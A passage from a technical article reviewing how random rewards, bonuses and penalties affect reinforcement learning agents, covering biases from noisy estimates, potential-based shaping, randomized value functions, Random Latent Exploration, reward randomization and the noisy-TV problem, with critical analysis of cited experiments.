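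An agent that prefers the constant action loses no reward on average if the means are equal, but in Haupt and Narayanan's simulations the preference lasted for a while even when the risky action was better. They prove that two changes remove the preference in the cases they analyse. One divides each reward by the square root of the agent's probability of choosing that action, and the other adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried actions.

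### Which bias wins?

Whether an agent favours or avoids actions with unpredictable rewards depends on how it uses its noisy value estimates and how it gets its data. Overvaluation occurs only when the agent uses the maximum of several noisy estimates to update another estimate. It gets worse with more noise, more actions of similar value and a higher discount factor. Avoidance occurs only when the agent's estimates determine which actions it tries next. A high learning rate makes avoidance worse, while exploration reduces it. In the roulette experiment, every trial updated the estimates for all bets, so the agent could not neglect any of them and only overvaluation was possible. In the choice between two buttons, the agent does not update its estimates using a maximum from a later state, so only avoidance is possible.

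When an agent meets both conditions, avoidance will usually last longer, because the agent keeps trying an overvalued action and so corrects its estimate, but rarely or never tries an undervalued one. Van Hasselt notes that this correction can reduce Q-learning's overestimation under ε-greedy exploration. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded data loses this correction, so overvaluation is more of a danger for it. Both biases can also appear in the same agent. It may enter the room with ten buttons because the best button looks good, then avoid whichever one last gave a bad result.

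### Can extra noise cure avoidance?

Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents get stuck in "boring areas", where rewards are low and vary little. Suppose the left arm of a slot machine always pays 0, while the right arm pays 1 on average with a standard deviation of 2.5. If an agent considers only the immediate reward and uses a learning rate of 0.05, its estimate for the right arm fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.4. Sooner or later the estimate falls below 0 and the agent switches to the left arm. The left arm's estimate stays at 0, so without exploration the agent never returns. To prevent this, they propose adding noise to the steadier rewards.

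Their method sorts rewards into bins by the size of the update each one caused, and measures the standard deviation S of the rewards in each bin. It then adds normal noise with standard deviation √(S_max² − S²) to each bin's rewards, where S_max is the largest S. This makes every bin as noisy as the noisiest one without changing any average.

They tested the remedy with 100 agents on these two arms, using a discount factor of 0.95. Every agent ended up on the left arm without added noise, but most chose the right arm with it. In a separate test without the remedy, they varied the noise of both arms. All 50 agents chose the right arm when the two were about equally noisy, and most chose the left when the right arm was much noisier.

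Adding noise to the left arm helps to some extent, because it can push that arm's estimate below the outdated estimate for the right arm, and the agent then returns to the right arm and collects new data. However, the underlying problem is the lack of data on the abandoned arm, and exploration supplies that data directly. A lower learning rate makes the initial mistake less likely, as Vivanti and colleagues acknowledge. Added noise also makes the arms harder to compare, since telling two equally noisy arms apart takes twice as many presses of each as when one of them is constant.

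The main experiment is also hard to reconcile with the stated update rule. The agents started with estimates of 20 for the right arm and 0 for the left. Under that rule, the right arm's estimate fluctuates around 20 with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so it has practically no chance of falling below 0. Exploration could raise the left arm's estimate to about 19, which would make a switch quite likely. But every further pull of the left arm would lower its estimate by 0.25%, and the agent should soon return to the right. The rule doesn't explain why the agents never recovered, so the program may have worked differently. A single run with a noisier right arm and some noise on the left fits the diagnosis better. In that run, the agent switched to the left arm at episode 40 and back at episode 320.

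Vivanti and colleagues describe a second problem, the "manipulative consultant". They argue that a value network will steer the agent towards steady rewards, because the network is trained to predict accurately and its errors are smaller where rewards vary less. Their slot-machine experiment does show smaller errors on the left arm, but they note that these errors had no effect on the policy. It isn't clear that such errors would affect the policy in a DQN either, because each training step reduces errors on data the agent has already collected and doesn't reward the network for changing what the agent does next.

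They also trained a DQN to drive a car in a simulated suburb for 2,500 games. The method began adding noise to rewards after game 1,000, and from then on the car's longest drives lasted longer than they did without the method. Adding the same amount of noise to every reward made them shorter. This is encouraging, but the comparison seems to rest on one training run per condition, and they did not check whether the original agent was stuck in a low-variance area.

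Sorting by the size of the update has its own flaw, because a noisy action whose reward happens to match expectations lands in the bin for small updates and also gets extra noise. A follow-up, *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* (Vivanti, 2021), trains several networks to predict the reward and adds noise where their average error is below its recent median.

### Learning the whole distribution

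Distributional reinforcement learning keeps the information about variability that an average discards. Gendron-Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *Going beyond average for reinforcement learning*, give the example of a train journey that takes 15 minutes on four days out of five and 30 minutes on the fifth. An ordinary agent learns the average of 18 minutes, which never actually occurs. A distributional agent learns that the journey takes 15 minutes with probability 0.8 and 30 with probability 0.2. The Bellman equation becomes a statement about a random return Z:

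Z(s, a) = R + γ Z(s′, a′)

Here R is the random reward, and the equals sign means both sides have the same distribution. Averaging both sides gives the ordinary equation for values.

Gendron-Bellemare and colleagues changed a DQN so that it assigned probabilities to 51 possible returns for each action instead of estimating only the average return. On Atari games, the modified agent reached 75% of a fully trained DQN's performance in a quarter of the training time. They credit much of the improvement to the agent's ability to model its own randomness, such as the chance that it will make a mistake and lose the game.

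Learning the distribution of returns doesn't by itself make an agent favour or avoid unpredictable rewards. If the agent still chooses the action with the highest average return, it ranks two actions with the same average equally, however much their returns vary. The biases in this section can also remain, because the learned distribution for an action the agent has stopped taking goes out of date, just as a learned average does.

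A designer who wants an agent to avoid risk has to change how it chooses. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) studies agents that weigh the mean reward against the variance, for example by maximizing the mean minus λ times the variance. The button that pays 1 with probability 0.6 has a variance of 0.24, so its score is 0.6 − 0.24λ, while the safe button scores 0.5. An agent prefers the risky button if its λ is below about 0.42. With a higher λ, it prefers the safe button even if it knows both distributions exactly. Such an agent is also harder to train, because switching between actions to learn about them makes its rewards more variable.

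## How do random bonuses and penalties compare with ordinary reward shaping?

Designers usually add rewards to a task to guide the agent, so they tie those rewards to what it does. This practice, called reward shaping, can fail even without randomness. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the bonus whenever it headed towards the goal.

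A random bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour can't encourage this kind of detour. But if its average isn't zero, it can change whether the agent learns to finish the task and how often it tries new actions.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of shaping that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

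F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, compare a bonus for progress with potential-based shaping, using a row of positions that leads to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the last, which gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, so it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, a step forward still gives 2 but a step back gives −4. The loop then totals −2, as it did before the shaping.

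The method works because the extra rewards cancel. Over a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Only the potential of the starting state remains in the sum, and the agent can't change where it starts. The value of every action in state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of actions doesn't change. If the episode can end, the potential must be zero afterwards, or the sum would also depend on when the episode ended.

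Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about how the task works. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result. For a particular task, more changes to the reward may be harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all of them.

Potential-based shaping can still make learning much easier. If the potential of each state equals its true optimal value, all the optimal values in the shaped task are zero, and the agent no longer has to learn about distant rewards. Designers usually can't do this exactly without first solving the task, but they can approximate it. In a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and 80% of attempted moves succeed, Ng and colleagues set each state's potential to minus its distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

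### What a random bonus adds on average

Suppose a designer instead adds a random bonus with mean m on every step, whatever the agent does. Optimal values depend only on average rewards, so the bonus changes them in the same way as a fixed payment of m. In a task that never ends, it adds

m + γm + γ²m + … = m/(1 − γ)

to the value of every action in every state, and no preference changes. This is a special case of potential-based shaping in which every state has the potential −m/(1 − γ). A bonus of 1 on half of all steps has a mean of 0.5, so at a discount factor of 0.99 it adds 50 to every value. The discounted bonuses an agent actually collects vary around 50 with a standard deviation of about 3.5.

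The shift does change preferences when the agent can end the episode, because ending it stops the bonuses. Suppose reaching a goal 20 steps away gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and all other steps give 0. Walking straight there is worth about 8.3 without the random bonus and about 17.4 with it. But with the bonus, never finishing is worth 50, so the best policy is to avoid the goal.

Penalties cause the opposite mistake. With a penalty of 1 on half of all steps, walking to the goal is worth about −0.8. If a hole one step from the start ends the episode and gives no reward of its own, falling into it is worth −0.5, so the best policy is to fall in.

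Randomness causes neither mistake, since a fixed reward of plus or minus 0.5 would produce the same values. The theorem also suggests making the potential zero after the episode, which the designer can do by giving a reward of m/(1 − γ) on the final step instead of the usual bonus. In the example with the goal, this reward is 50, which makes up for all the bonuses the agent loses by finishing. Fixed-length episodes also avoid the problem, because every policy then collects bonuses for the same number of steps.

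### Random penalties for a robot arm

Vargas and colleagues tested random bonuses and penalties on FetchSlide, a simulated robot task described in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018). A robot arm has to hit a puck across a slippery table so that it stops at a target beyond the arm's reach. The normal reward for each step is 0 if the puck is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise.

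The robot learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), which trains a critic network to estimate the value of each action and an actor network to choose actions with high estimated value. Because an untrained robot almost never hits the target, Vargas and colleagues combined DDPG with the method from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). When the puck stops in the wrong place, this method stores the episode a second time as though that place had been the target, so the robot can learn how to send a puck there.

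Ordinary shaping had done badly on tasks like these. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried replacing the reward of −1 or 0 with various rewards based on the object's distance from the target, but the robot solved none of their three tasks. They suggest that these rewards differed too much from the real criterion for success, and that penalties for wrong moves discouraged exploration. In some runs, the robot learned not to touch the object.

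Vargas and colleagues kept the original reward and varied the size of the random bonus or penalty (from −15 to +10), how often it occurred, and whether it fell on failing steps, successful steps or both. They trained each robot for 96,000 episodes, then tested it for 1,000 episodes on the original reward. The table gives the results and the average rewards that follow from some of these settings, before any relabelling of targets.

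| Added during training | Average for a failing step | Average for a successful step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | baseline |
| −1 on every step | −2 | −1 | among the best |
| −5 on half of failing steps | −3.5 | 0 | best of all |
| −10 on 30% of failing steps | −4 | 0 | second best |
| +1 on 80% of all steps | −0.2 | 0.8 | little or no learning |

With a random penalty of −1 that could fall on any step, performance improved as the penalty became more frequent. With −5 on failing steps, performance peaked when the penalty was applied half the time, and with −10 it peaked at 30%. Random bonuses of 1 made learning worse, and when they arrived on more than half of all steps, the robot seemed to stop learning.

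### Did randomness make the difference?

Vargas and colleagues interpret the penalties as pressure that makes the agent learn faster, and suggest that occasional penalties "for no good reason" may be useful. However, one of their best settings applied a penalty of 1 on every step, with no randomness. As the probability of this penalty increased, performance kept improving up to 100%, even though the penalty's variance is highest at 50% and zero at 100%. The two best settings overall also have similar average rewards for failure (−3.5 and −4), but different standard deviations for their penalties (2.5 and about 4.6). Both patterns suggest that the average matters more than the randomness.

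The paper says positive bonuses do harm because they cancel the original penalties and make it unclear which actions are good, but the average totals don't support this explanation. In the paper's example, a robot that succeeds halfway through a 60-step episode earns −30, and a bonus of 1 on half of all steps raises its expected total to 0. The same bonus raises the total for a robot that never succeeds from −60 to −30. Success is still worth 30 more than failure, and the robot can't collect extra bonuses by prolonging the episode.

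A more plausible explanation involves the relabelled data, which received no bonuses or penalties. About 80% of the transitions the robot learned from had a substituted target. With an average bonus of m on all steps, Vargas and colleagues estimate that the average reward in the combined data is −1 + m for a failing step and 0.2m for a successful one. The gap between success and failure is therefore

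0.2m − (−1 + m) = 1 − 0.8m

A penalty of 1 on every step widens the gap from 1 to 1.8, while a bonus of 1 on 80% of steps narrows it to 0.36. The formula is rough because it assumes that all failing steps have their original target. As Andrychowicz and colleagues describe the method, relabelled steps also earn −1 when the puck is not at the new target. But relabelled steps succeed more often than original ones, so penalties still widen the gap and bonuses still narrow it. Vargas and colleagues argue that positive bonuses would do less harm if the relabelled reward also rose to +1.

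When only failing steps carry penalties, the average reward is −3.5 for failure and 0 for success. This is the original reward multiplied by 3.5, so the best policy stays the same, but the robot may learn differently. Andrychowicz and colleagues also penalize the actor for extreme outputs, and the penalty on outputs matters less when rewards are larger in magnitude. The robot may then be freer to make the forceful movements that sliding a puck requires.

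A limit on the critic's targets could also explain why large penalties stopped helping. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98 and limited the targets to between −50 and 0, the full range of possible values under the original reward. Vargas and colleagues do not say whether they kept this limit. If they did, then at an average of −3.5 per failing step, all positions more than about 17 steps from success would have the same target of −50. At −10 per step, the same would be true of all positions more than about five steps away, so the critic would learn the same value for a fairly good position as for a hopeless one. With large positive bonuses, targets would instead be capped at the upper limit of 0.

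Because the robots were trained with only one seed, it is also unclear how large any of these effects were. The five test seeds varied only the test episodes, so they don't show how the results would change if the robots were trained again. The paper therefore has no support for the claim in its abstract that the method reduces variability from seed to seed. The experiment included about 75 combinations of amount, frequency and timing, and the best of 75 noisy results is likely to be partly due to luck. A steady trend across many settings is less likely to arise by chance, but if this seed happened to be bad for the original reward, many of the alternatives would look like improvements.

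The training runs were also short. Vargas and colleagues trained for 96,000 episodes, while Plappert and colleagues trained on FetchSlide for 380,000 with each of five seeds. A setting that is ahead after 96,000 episodes may only learn faster at first and not perform better in the end.

The paper defines P as the probability of receiving the ordinary reward with no bonus, but its discussion of the results uses P as the probability that the bonus arrives. Under the formal definition, the second-best setting would have a penalty of −10 on 70% of failing steps, for an average of −8 instead of −4. The table above follows the discussion, which fits better with Vargas and colleagues' report that performance peaked when robots earned around −200 per training episode. A robot that fails on 50 of its 60 steps would earn −200 at −4 per failing step, but −400 at −8.

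### Constant shifts as optimism or caution

A bonus can affect how an agent learns even if it changes no preference. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that shaping with a potential Φ has the same effect on tabular Q-learning as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial Q-values. Given the same experiences, the two learners make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between Q-values, as in ε-greedy exploration.

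A constant bonus m corresponds to a potential of −m/(1 − γ), so it is equivalent to starting with lower value estimates, while a constant penalty is equivalent to starting with higher ones. Suppose an agent starts with estimates of 0 for buttons A and B, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and otherwise give 0. It always presses the button with the higher estimate and chooses at random if they tie. The first button to give a reward gets a positive estimate. Later failures shrink that estimate but never reduce it to 0, so the agent never presses the other button again. In 40% of cases, the button it keeps pressing is B.

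Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the rewards 0 and −1, so a button's estimate falls below 0 the first time it fails, and the untried button looks better. Every agent now tries both. The penalty doesn't change the gap between the buttons, but it makes the agent optimistic about what it hasn't tried. The effect can be large in tasks with many steps. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that an agent with pessimistic initial estimates may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. With optimistic estimates in a deterministic environment, the time is only polynomial.

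In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) extended this idea to neural networks, whose initial estimates are usually close to 0. They subtracted 0.5 from every reward for a DQN on five exploration tasks, MountainCar and four grid worlds, and the agent explored better than an ordinary DQN. With a positive curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states, the agent did worse than an ordinary DQN, apparently because the bonus started out positive everywhere and so made the agent pessimistic. The curiosity reward helped when they subtracted a constant to keep it negative.

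These results suggest another reason why penalties helped the robot arm and bonuses hurt it, and this one doesn't involve randomness either. But optimism may not fully explain Sun and colleagues' results either. If reaching the goal ends the episode, a constant penalty also gives the agent a stronger reason to get there quickly, as in the example with the goal 20 steps away.

Sun and colleagues found that bonuses can help when agents learn from fixed sets of recorded data, where overvaluation is harder to correct. A constant positive shift in the reward made these agents more cautious about actions missing from the data and improved their performance, while a negative shift made it worse. They ran every experiment ten times. They note that there is no theory for choosing the size of the shift.

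Random Reward Shift, a method for ordinary robot control, chooses randomly between value networks and adds no noise to the rewards, so it is less like random bonuses than its name suggests. It trains three networks on the same experience, each with a different constant added to its rewards (−0.5, 0 or +0.5), and picks one at random for each policy update. It outperformed TD3, a successor to DDPG, in all five environments tested.

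### A test that separates randomness from the average

To find out whether the randomness of the penalties has its own effect, an experimenter would have to vary it separately from the average penalty. For the best setting on FetchSlide, this requires four versions of the reward for a failing step, with the reward for success fixed at 0.

| Reward for a failing step | Average | Random? |
|---|---|---|
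| −1 | −1 | no |
| −1 or −6 with equal probability | −3.5 | yes |
| −3.5 | −3.5 | no |
| −3.5 or +1.5 with equal probability | −1 | yes |

If only the average matters, the two versions averaging −3.5 should perform equally well, as should the two averaging −1. If randomness helps, the random version in each pair should perform better. The experimenter would have to apply the same rule to relabelled transitions, set the critic's limits wide enough for every version, and repeat the training with many seeds. For example, if success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, each version needs 32 seeds for a 5-point difference to equal two standard errors.

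Vargas and colleagues ran only the first two versions, with one training seed. Sun and colleagues tested constant shifts alone, and Romoff, Henderson and colleagues tested zero-mean noise alone. Their experiments used different tasks and algorithms, so combining their results can't replace a direct comparison.

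## Can random rewards help an agent explore?

Random rewards can help an agent explore if each draw lasts long enough to guide a series of actions. Vargas and colleagues' robot arm got a new draw at every step, which could change its average reward but not steer it towards anything in particular.

Two programs move along a line of squares. The first tosses a coin before every step to choose between left and right. Most of its steps cancel, so after 100 steps it is typically about 10 squares from where it started. The second tosses a coin once and keeps going in the direction it chose, so after 100 steps it is 100 squares away.

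If the designer draws a new random bonus at every step, the average bonus is the same everywhere, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another. The designer can instead draw one random direction at the start of an episode and reward the agent for moving that way, which gives it a reason to keep going until the episode ends.

### A chain that defeats random actions

*Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and Wen, 2014) illustrates the problem with a chain of N states. The agent starts at the left end, has N − 1 steps, and gets a reward of 1 only if it reaches the right end. Moving left always works, but moving right has a 1/N chance of taking the agent left instead.

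Most agents explore by dithering, or adding some randomness to each choice of action, as ε-greedy does. Until the agent receives its first reward, all its estimates are zero, so it effectively tosses a coin at every step. To reach the end, it has to choose to move right N − 1 times in a row, which happens in one episode out of 2^(N−1). Success is even rarer because some moves fail. With 20 states, the agent takes an average of about 1.4 million episodes to reach the end, and each additional state roughly doubles that number.

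*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a harder version in which the agent is penalized for exploring. At each step, the agent moves down one row of an N × N grid and either left or right. Each step to the right along the diagonal carries a penalty of 0.01/N. The bottom right corner holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability. The agent must also learn which of its two actions moves it right in each cell.

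An agent that only follows its best current estimate never visits the corner, because the contents are worth 0 on average and the trip carries a penalty. Dithering takes about 2^N episodes to reach it, which is more than a quadrillion for N = 50. An agent can instead draw "treasure" or "bomb" at random before each episode and act on that assumption until the episode ends. In half the episodes it draws "treasure" and heads right as far as it knows how. On each of these trips it learns the correct action in at least one more cell, so on average it finds the best policy within 2N episodes, or 100 for N = 50.

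### Randomised value functions

In most tasks the designer can't list the possibilities like this. Randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), the algorithm in both papers, gets a similar effect by adding noise to rewards the agent has already received. In the 2017 version, the algorithm does the following for each episode:

1. It takes every stored transition (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) and adds a fresh draw of normal noise to the reward.
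2. It fits a value function to these altered records by least squares, looking one step ahead, then two, and so on up to the length of an episode.
3. It takes the action with the highest estimated value at every step of the episode, then stores the new transitions with their true rewards.

The noise has the most effect on the actions the agent has tried least. If the noise in each reward has standard deviation s, the noise in an action's average reward after n tries has standard deviation s/√n. With s = 1, this is 1 after one try, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred.

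Suppose an agent has pressed button A 100 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and button B four times, with one success. With s = 1, B looks better than A in about 25% of draws, so the agent soon tries B again. Once the agent has pressed each button 100 times and correctly estimates their averages at 0.6 and 0.4, B looks better in 8% of draws. After 1,000 presses of each, B looks better in about four draws in a million. Exploration fades by itself, whereas an ε-greedy agent with a fixed ε keeps pressing B at the same rate. The random draws also counter the hot stove effect, because the agent still occasionally chooses an action with few tries and poor results.

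If the agent has never tried an action, it has no rewards for that action to alter, so RLSVI also draws a random starting estimate for each action. This estimate loses its influence as the agent collects data.

In a task with many steps, the noise also affects actions that lead towards the uncertain one. Suppose the only unfamiliar action is at the end of a long corridor. A high noise draw raises that action's estimated value, and because each state's value includes the value of the next, the whole corridor looks better and the agent walks to the end. Osband and colleagues point out that the algorithm has to keep the same noise throughout the steps of the fit. With new noise at each step, high and low draws would partly cancel before their effect reached the start of the corridor.

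The spread of RLSVI's value estimates reflects the agent's uncertainty and shrinks as the agent learns. Distributional reinforcement learning instead learns the variation in returns, which remains however much data the agent has.

For tabular tasks with H steps per episode, the expected regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy) after L episodes is at most of the order of

H² √(XAL)

where X is the number of states at each step, A is the number of actions, and logarithmic factors are left out. The loss per episode falls as 1/√L, and the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to X instead of exponentially. This guarantee covers the average over tasks from a particular random family, so individual tasks could be worse. It also calls for a lot of noise. With rewards of 0 or 1 and 20 steps per episode, the noise on each reward has a standard deviation of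 about 35, although the agent can't earn more than 20 in the whole episode.

Refitting a large neural network before every episode would take too long. Osband and colleagues instead propose training several networks side by side. For each network, every stored reward gets its own noise term, which never changes. The agent picks one network at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends.

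### Coin tosses in the agent's memory

Purely random rewards can help an agent explore if it mixes them with real ones. Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2019) showed this for bandit problems in *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*. Before each choice, their algorithm adds a fixed number of fake rewards for every real reward in its history. Each fake reward is 0 or 1, decided by a fair coin toss. The algorithm then picks the action with the highest combined average of real and fake rewards, and tosses new coins for the next choice.

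The fake rewards pull every average towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so on average they don't change the ranking. Their random variation produces the exploration. When the number of fake rewards per real one is a, the effect on the ranking is about the same as adding noise with standard deviation √a/2 to every real reward. Four fake rewards per real one therefore correspond to s = 1, and the percentages for buttons A and B above apply here too. The fake rewards do no lasting damage because the algorithm never stores them as evidence. Kveton and colleagues proved that when the gaps between actions are fixed, regret over T choices grows no faster than in proportion to log T, which is close to the best possible rate.

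*Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Ishfaq, Cui and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to tasks with many steps. A single noisy fit can make an unfamiliar action look worse than it is, so the paper's algorithm makes several fits with independent noise and uses the highest estimate. If each of ten fits has a 50% chance of being too low, all ten will be too low about once in 1,000 times. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates also causes Q-learning to overvalue actions, but here the overvaluation is deliberate because it gets the agent to try unfamiliar actions.

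Their regret bound grows as √T and holds even for the worst task the assumptions allow, whereas the RLSVI result above holds only on average. The bound also depends on the eluder dimension, a measure of how many observations a learner may need before it can predict the rest. The eluder dimension can be enormous for neural networks, so the bound gives little reason to expect low regret in deep reinforcement learning.

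### Random Latent Exploration

Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler method that works with ordinary deep learning algorithms. Random Latent Exploration (RLE) adds a bonus to the task's reward:

F(s, z) = φ(s) · z

Here φ(s) is a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from the state, and z is a random list of the same length. The dot product multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. RLE draws a new z at the start of each trajectory and feeds it to the policy and value networks as an extra input. It gives the agent the bonus for each state the agent reaches and trains both networks on the combined reward with PPO. In long Atari games, it also draws a new z after 1,280 steps.

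Suppose φ(s) is the agent's position relative to the centre of a room. If z points north-east, the agent earns a bonus in the north-east corner and a penalty in the south-west one. The next z may point south, and all directions are equally likely, so each position's bonus averages to zero over many draws. But during a single trajectory the bonus is a fixed function of position, so the agent can learn to collect it.

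The agent can only do this if it receives z as an input. Otherwise, the bonus for a given position would change unpredictably between trajectories, and the agent would learn only its average, which is zero. When Mahankali and colleagues removed z from the networks' inputs, scores fell on Venture, an Atari game with sparse rewards.

The first test of RLE used a grid of four connected rooms with a reward of 1 in the far corner. Over five seeds, RLE averaged 0.6 and ordinary PPO averaged 0. NoisyNet, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the rewards, also averaged 0.6.

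Again with five seeds, RLE had a higher average score than PPO in at least 40 of 57 Atari games, although some differences were tiny. The table shows some of the largest gains and losses. It includes random network distillation (RND), which gives a bonus for unfamiliar states.

| Game | PPO | RND | RLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1,020 | 11,822 | 13,290 |
| Video Pinball | 32,654 | 35,276 | 84,826 |
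| Venture | 401 | 969 | 783 |
| Hero | 25,496 | 14,695 | 9,669 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,077 | 4,407 | 79 |

Montezuma's Revenge is the best-known test of exploration on Atari, because the player has to do many things correctly before the first reward. Mahankali and colleagues say that RLE does not improve performance on this game, but this understates the problem, because RLE scored far below PPO without any bonus.

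Besides the bonus, RLE differed from PPO in the Atari comparison by using a learning rate three times as high and a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value at 0.999, but only 0.7% at 0.99. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving more weight to distant rewards.

On nine simulated robot tasks, RLE did better than PPO on most and about as well as RND overall. Its largest gains were on two tasks in which a robot hand turns an object to a target position. Mahankali and colleagues also tested PPO with a white noise bonus, drawn anew from a normal distribution at every step regardless of the state, and RLE did better than this version in a large majority of tasks. This supports the idea that randomness has to be structured to help. It doesn't show how much timing matters by itself, because the white noise differed from RLE's bonus both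 in how often it changed and in being unrelated to the state.

### Random games and random tasks

A designer can also keep a random reward fixed for a whole training run. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* to help agents that learn together find better ways of cooperating. Their basic example is the stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. In one version, each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets −50 and the other gets 3.

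If the partner hunts the stag with probability q, the expected reward is 4q − 50(1 − q) for hunting the stag and 3q + (1 − q) for hunting the hare, so the stag is better only if q is above 51/52, or about 98%. Agents that start with random policies will therefore almost always learn to hunt hares. Dithering makes this worse, because a partner that has settled on the stag but acts at random 10% of the time still picks the hare 5% of the time, which is enough to make the stag a bad choice.

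Tang and colleagues train agents on several versions of the game with randomly drawn payoffs. They then compare the policies in the original game and continue training from the best one. If the four payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, then in a quarter of games the stag is the better choice whatever the partner does. With ten randomly drawn games, there is a 94% chance of at least one such game. Two agents trained on such a game will both hunt the stag, and when they return to the original payoffs, neither gains by switching to hares.

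They also applied the method to grid-world games and to Agar.io, an online game in which players grow by absorbing smaller ones. In these larger games, they randomised the weights on a set of features that make up the reward, so the designer must already have some idea which events might matter.

Random reward functions can also prepare an agent for tasks its designer hasn't chosen yet. In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) started with recorded behaviour without task rewards. They generated many reward functions, including random goals to reach, random linear functions of the state and small random neural networks. An encoder network learned to summarise each function from a sample of states and their rewards, and the agent learned a policy that takes this summary as an input, much as RLE's policy takes z. For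 a new task, the designer supplies a small set of states with their rewards, and the agent can attempt the task without further training. However, an agent that learns only from recordings can't discover parts of the environment they don't show.

In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) draw reward functions at random to keep an agent from settling on a single answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the designer thinks there is a 60% chance that a user wants the first and a 40% chance that they want the second. An ordinary agent maximizes the average reward, so it learns to give the first answer every time.

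Their method, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), samples n answers from the policy, scores them all with the same randomly drawn reward function, and in its main version counts only the best score. With two samples, and probability p of giving the first answer, the objective is

0.6 × [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.4 × [1 − p²]

The first bracket is the chance that at least one of the two samples is the first answer, and the second is the same chance for the second answer. The total is highest at p = 0.6, so the agent learns to give each answer with the probability the designer assigns to it. With five samples, the best p falls to about 0.53.

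The timing of the draw matters here too, because the same reward function has to score the whole set. If each answer were scored by a separate draw of the reward function, the first would succeed 60% of the time and the second 40%, independently of the rest of the set. The best policy would again be to give the first answer every time.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model with two opposite reward functions. The two rewards averaged zero for every response, so an ordinary policy gradient learned nothing, but ROSA learned to produce the kind of response that each function rewarded. They also trained a model on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each of which rewarded correct answers of a different length. The ROSA model gave answers of all four lengths and was as accurate as a model trained in the ordinary way, whose answers were mostly of medium length. Finally,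 they trained models with eight judges per problem, of which six, three or one had the right answer, and report that ROSA worked better than ordinary training when some judges were wrong.

ROSA needs more information than ordinary training, since the designer has to supply separate reward functions and their probabilities. If each answer has only one averaged score, the method has no separate reward functions to draw from.

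### Agents that get stuck on randomness

Many exploration methods give the agent a bonus for surprise. A network predicts what the agent will see next, and the bonus is the size of the prediction error. As the agent spends time in a place, the predictions improve and the bonus there falls, so the agent explores elsewhere.

This scheme fails when the agent can watch a television that shows random images. Suppose the prediction error in a corridor starts at 1 and halves with each visit, so the agent can never get a total bonus of more than 2 there. If the error in front of the television stays at 0.25, the agent gets a total bonus of 2 in eight steps, and the total keeps growing for as long as it watches. The agent's best policy is to stay there. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed such a television in a simulated maze and let the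 agent change the channel. The television drastically slowed learning in agents whose bonus was prediction error.

In this case the randomness is in the observations, not in the bonus rule. The rule rewards prediction error, which can't be negative, so the bonus doesn't average out to zero. RLSVI is less vulnerable because its noise shrinks as s/√n whatever is on the screen, as long as the agent treats the television as one state. RLE's bonus doesn't depend on prediction errors. When Mahankali and colleagues made observations random in a small patch of their four-room grid, the agent found the patch and still went on to explore elsewhere.

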